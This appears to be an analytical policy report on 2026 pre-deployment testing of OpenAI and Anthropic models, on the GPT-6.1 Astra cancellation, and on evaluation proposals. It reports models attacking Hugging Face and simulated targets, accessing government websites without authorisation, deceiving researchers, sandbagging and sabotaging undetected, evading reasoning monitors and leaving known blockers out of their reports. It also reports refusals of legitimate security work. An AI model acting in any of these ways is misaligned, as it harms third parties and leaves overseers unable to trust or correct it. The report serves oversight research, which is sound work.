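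OpenAI spent part of August testing how dangerous Astra was. The model had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark of known software flaws, but its training data might have included some of the answers. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it produced working attacks on a well-protected browser and on an operating system. OpenAI took 25 days to go from suspecting a Critical rating to confirming it, using new test material and specialists' time. Running the old benchmark faster could not have settled the question, because Astra already had the maximum score.

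The breach also led OpenAI to create a new test. It took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the benchmark the models had been working on when they attacked Hugging Face, and placed tempting targets around them in a simulation. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. At that rate, five independent runs would have had a 98% chance of revealing Sol's behaviour. OpenAI had enough time to run such a test before the breach, but it didn't have one. METR had noticed in June that Sol cheated unusually often, but cheating on a software task doesn't show that a model will attack another company.

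Astra also refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from the delay, because OpenAI compared two different models rather than Astra before and after the extra weeks. OpenAI also credited Astra's better alignment partly to long-running projects. Scores from an Astra checkpoint saved before the pause would be much better evidence.

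OpenAI's internal rule changes are easier to connect to the breach. According to Astra's system card, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that could block a model from internal use. A model that passed was restricted for a period before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI also encrypted Astra's checkpoints and paused any work that did not meet the new rules.

OpenAI still launched Astra with a serious problem unsolved. When instructed to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI argued that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. With more weeks of measurement, OpenAI might have described the problem more precisely, but solving it would also have required a better way to monitor the model.

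Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave businesses access first so that they could repair weaknesses in their systems. Only a small group of testers, including the US government, could use Astra's full cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI planned to extend this access to more defenders once it was confident that the safeguards had "the right calibration".

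Strict safeguards can also hurt the people they should protect. OpenAI warned that Astra might refuse or interrupt legitimate security work. Anthropic's models had already refused to help Hugging Face respond to the July attack. The company used an open Chinese model instead, Forlini reported.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September, 25 days after Astra's launch, that it would not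 release the new model.

Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent and the company had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. An agent that keeps trying after an error will finish more of its work, but it may also keep looking for a way around a restriction. A developer can't necessarily fix this with a quick patch, because the patch may weaken the ability the developer wanted to sell.

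OpenAI appears to have kept the promise it made after the GPT-4o episode by blocking a model because of its behaviour. But it made the decision in unusual circumstances. A week earlier, it had paused training after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. It announced the cancellation the day before its developer conference and a meeting between AI executives and President Trump. OpenAI also still had a new flagship to sell, GPT-6 Astra, which was less than four weeks old. A company with an older product and less public attention might have decided differently.

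The cancellation did not apply to every GPT-6.1 model. On 26 October, OpenAI published a card for GPT-6.1 Terra, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It includes tests of whether the model respects warnings, accepts that a command has been blocked and avoids deceiving users.

Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected the views of several independent scientists. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but said such choices should not depend on a company's voluntary process. He warned that OpenAI could train a model to do better on the tests it had failed without fixing the cause, and he wanted evidence that any improvement held in other situations. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the information OpenAI had released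 did not show how likely the model was to cause harm, so outsiders could not tell whether the model had missed the standard narrowly or by a long way.

Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield thought slowing development was the wrong aim and wanted governments to set enforceable limits. Baronchelli favoured continuing research but slowing deployment until companies had dealt with these risks. The disagreement matters because, without a rule on what the developer must show, the developer can end a delay whenever it decides it has waited long enough.

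### How GPT-6.2 Astra passed

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after it cancelled version 6.1. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised better professional work, coding and computer use at lower cost. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the system card, which says that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

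That fault resembles one of OpenAI's reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1, that the model was not honest with the people supervising it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on "blocker deception", but without comparable scores for GPT-6.1, outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI had improved the model's honesty. GPT-6.2 seems to have passed mainly because it behaved as well overall as the last model on sale and had stronger safeguards. Small declines in honesty, like small gains in ability, could add up over several releases.

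Similar alignment scores are also less reassuring for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra, because the newer model showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading the monitoring of its reasoning. Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI was losing ground. The results make it harder to rule out that GPT-6.2 behaves worse in real use, though they don't prove that it does. GPT-6.2 was also the first model OpenAI released to the public with a High rating for AI self-improvement, so the company had to judge a more capable model on weaker evidence.

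SecureBio, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-6.2 Astra for biological risks before its release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave it access on 26 October and new configurations on 6 November. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, after 15 working days.

In one test, SecureBio asks an agent to get past the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. With the external biology filters switched off, earlier pre-release models had refused every request, but the first version of GPT-6.2 refused only 2.1%. It sometimes replaced the dangerous genetic sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, but a user might have been able to apply that help to the dangerous sequence.

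SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October, four days after getting access. OpenAI then supplied an updated version, which refused every request in the test. Versions with the full public safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault would have mattered mainly if someone got past the filters or OpenAI switched them off for a trusted customer. SecureBio found the problem within days because it already had a suitable test. The remaining two weeks gave OpenAI time to repair the model and SecureBio time to check the repair, which would have been difficult in a three-day testing window.

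The same assessment shows why an update that looks small needs new safeguard tests. GPT-6.2 scored about 61% on two sets of virology questions, roughly three percentage points more than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and did worse than Astra on two other sets. SecureBio saw no sudden increase in the model's biological abilities. A developer that looked only at those scores could reasonably have classed GPT-6.2 as a minor update, reused the earlier refusal results and missed the fall in refusals from 100% to 2.1%.

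### Holds by the US government

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. An executive order in June had called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licence requirement, but Lawfare's analysis of the episode, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), concluded that a licensing system existed in practice.

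The government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI published one system card for this preview and another for the full launch, so outsiders can compare its conclusions before and after the hold. In the first card, OpenAI said it would use the preview to continue testing and work closely with partners. The second card lists six main safety points instead of five, but in both cards OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and as below High in AI self-improvement.

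The extra time may have improved the safeguards without affecting the ratings. But it did not lead OpenAI to build the test that later showed how readily Sol attacked surrounding systems. OpenAI built that test only after the breach of Hugging Face.

Anthropic's 19 days are even harder to interpret because the Commerce Department's order, rather than a testing plan, determined how long the models were unavailable. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials would not disclose details of the government's testing framework. Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging whether government testers find faults that developers miss.

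Thirty calendar days contain at most 22 working days, so a developer that gave the government the full period would just meet the European standard of 20. The words "up to" also allow a much shorter period. Government access could still be useful if officials have classified threat information that private testers lack, but they would need enough staff and computing power to use it.

In December, the White House set deadlines for AI companies to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to do both by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors could start work a month before they know the standards. They may be able to check whether a company followed its own rules or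 responded to an alert, but that would not replace testing the model.

The auditors' independence is also in question, because each company is to hire its own. Science Media Centre quotes Barez warning that companies might capture the rules for outside evaluation for their own benefit. An auditor would have less reason to be lenient if a regulator chose it, or if the company could not dismiss it over an unwelcome finding.

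### Why launch may be the wrong checkpoint

METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that the danger from powerful AI can begin inside the company, a point it made again later with GPT-5. It contrasted this with cars and toys, which are tested before sale because most of the danger begins when customers use them. METR wanted developers to look for dangerous abilities earlier and to tell outsiders more about the models they use internally.

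Apollo Research made a similar case in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). A company may use its best model to speed up AI research long before releasing it. If the model helps build its successor, abilities could grow quickly while outsiders still judge the company by its older products. Stix and colleagues worried about losing control of such systems and about a small group gaining great power unnoticed. They recommended extending safety frameworks to internal use and limiting who may use a new model and for what.

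The breach of Hugging Face supports the argument for testing earlier, because one of the models had not been released and the victim was not a customer. Testing that model only before launch would have been too late. But some faults do not exist until the developer has built the product. For example, instructions that an attacker hides in a customer's email have no effect until an agent can read the email.

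Developers can divide the work between several checkpoints:

| When testers get access | What they can still prevent | What they may have to leave until later |
|---|---|---|
| During training | Further training of a model that is already too dangerous for its environment | Tests of the final safeguards |
| Before internal use | Sabotage, deception or unauthorised actions while staff use the model | Attacks on the public product |
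| Before launch | Jailbreaks, prompt injection and faults in the product | Harm that has already happened inside the company |

Testing at all three points would take more work than testing only at the end, but the developer could reuse some of it, such as by writing a test of deception during training and running it again before launch. The developer would also learn about a problem while it could still change the training, instead of a few days before the release date it had promised customers.

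Stricter rules that apply only to launch, and not to internal use, could give companies a reason to keep their most capable systems private for longer. The public would then be safer from misuse of those systems but would know less about what the companies could do with them.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer during training and internal use. Embedded evaluations began in November 2026, with limits on evaluators' access. They address a weakness of ordinary outside testing, in which an evaluator sees one or two versions of a model shortly before launch and has to trust the developer's answers about everything else.

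How useful an embedded evaluator is depends on their access. To detect a model that exceeds its authority, the evaluator needs records of what the model did for the company's staff, preferably with its written reasoning. A demonstration on selected tasks would show much less. The evaluator also needs those records quickly. OpenAI missed the attack on Hugging Face for a week, and an evaluator who received a monthly summary would have missed it for longer.

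Developers have sensible reasons to limit access. Each additional person with access to a checkpoint creates another possible way for it to be stolen, and OpenAI responded to Astra's abilities by restricting and encrypting its checkpoints. Internal records may also contain trade secrets or employees' private messages. Evaluators could avoid some of these problems by working on the company's computers and taking no data away, but the company would then control the equipment they depend on.

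Closer access can make it harder for evaluators to stay independent. Someone who works with a developer's staff for months may come to share their assumptions or hesitate to publish a criticism that would end the arrangement. Even without such access, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish two of its reports. An agreement could reduce the pressure on evaluators by fixing the length of their access in advance and guaranteeing their right to publish their conclusions, provided they leave out confidential details.

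Embedding evaluators in companies also leaves fewer people to test other models, and METR already skips some. An organisation that puts two full-time evaluators in each of the seven companies in Segreto's count needs 14 people before it does any separate testing. Concentrating on the companies with the most capable unreleased models would take fewer people, but the evaluators would have to know which companies those are.

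### A fixed wait before internal use

Another proposal is to require a fixed wait before a developer's staff can use a new model. OpenAI's blocking tests and restricted period for Astra have a similar purpose, but the company can decide how long the restriction lasts. A fixed period would protect testers from a manager who wants to shorten the wait because the model is useful or a rival is catching up.

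A two-week wait would allow 8,400 runs at the earlier example's rate of 600 a day. If the runs were independent and the model behaved as it would in real use, testers would have a 57% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 tasks. They could also read the most worrying records, which may be more valuable than doing more runs.

The wait would set research back by less than two weeks, because staff could keep using the previous model. METR estimates that AI speeds up Anthropic's research by a factor of 1.9. If a new model would raise that to 2.1, a two-week wait would lose the company the equivalent of 2.8 days of work without AI, which it could make up in about a day and a third at the new speed. If the new model doubled the factor to 3.8, the same wait would set research back by a full week. The pressure to break the rule would therefore be greatest when a new model was a large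 advance, which is also when testers would most need the time.

A fixed waiting period suits some updates better than others. A minor correction might not need two weeks, while a model with unfamiliar abilities might need two months. The rule would also have to define when the wait begins, because a developer saves many checkpoints during training and could call a much-changed model a continuation of an old one. A company could also wait the required time without running any useful tests. Requiring specific tests, and extending the wait when nobody can explain a result, would address some of these objections but would bring back the need for judgement.

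A waiting period also can't protect anyone from a test that goes wrong, because testers must be able to use the model during it. The models that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test at the time. A developer would have to secure the test environment before the waiting period began.
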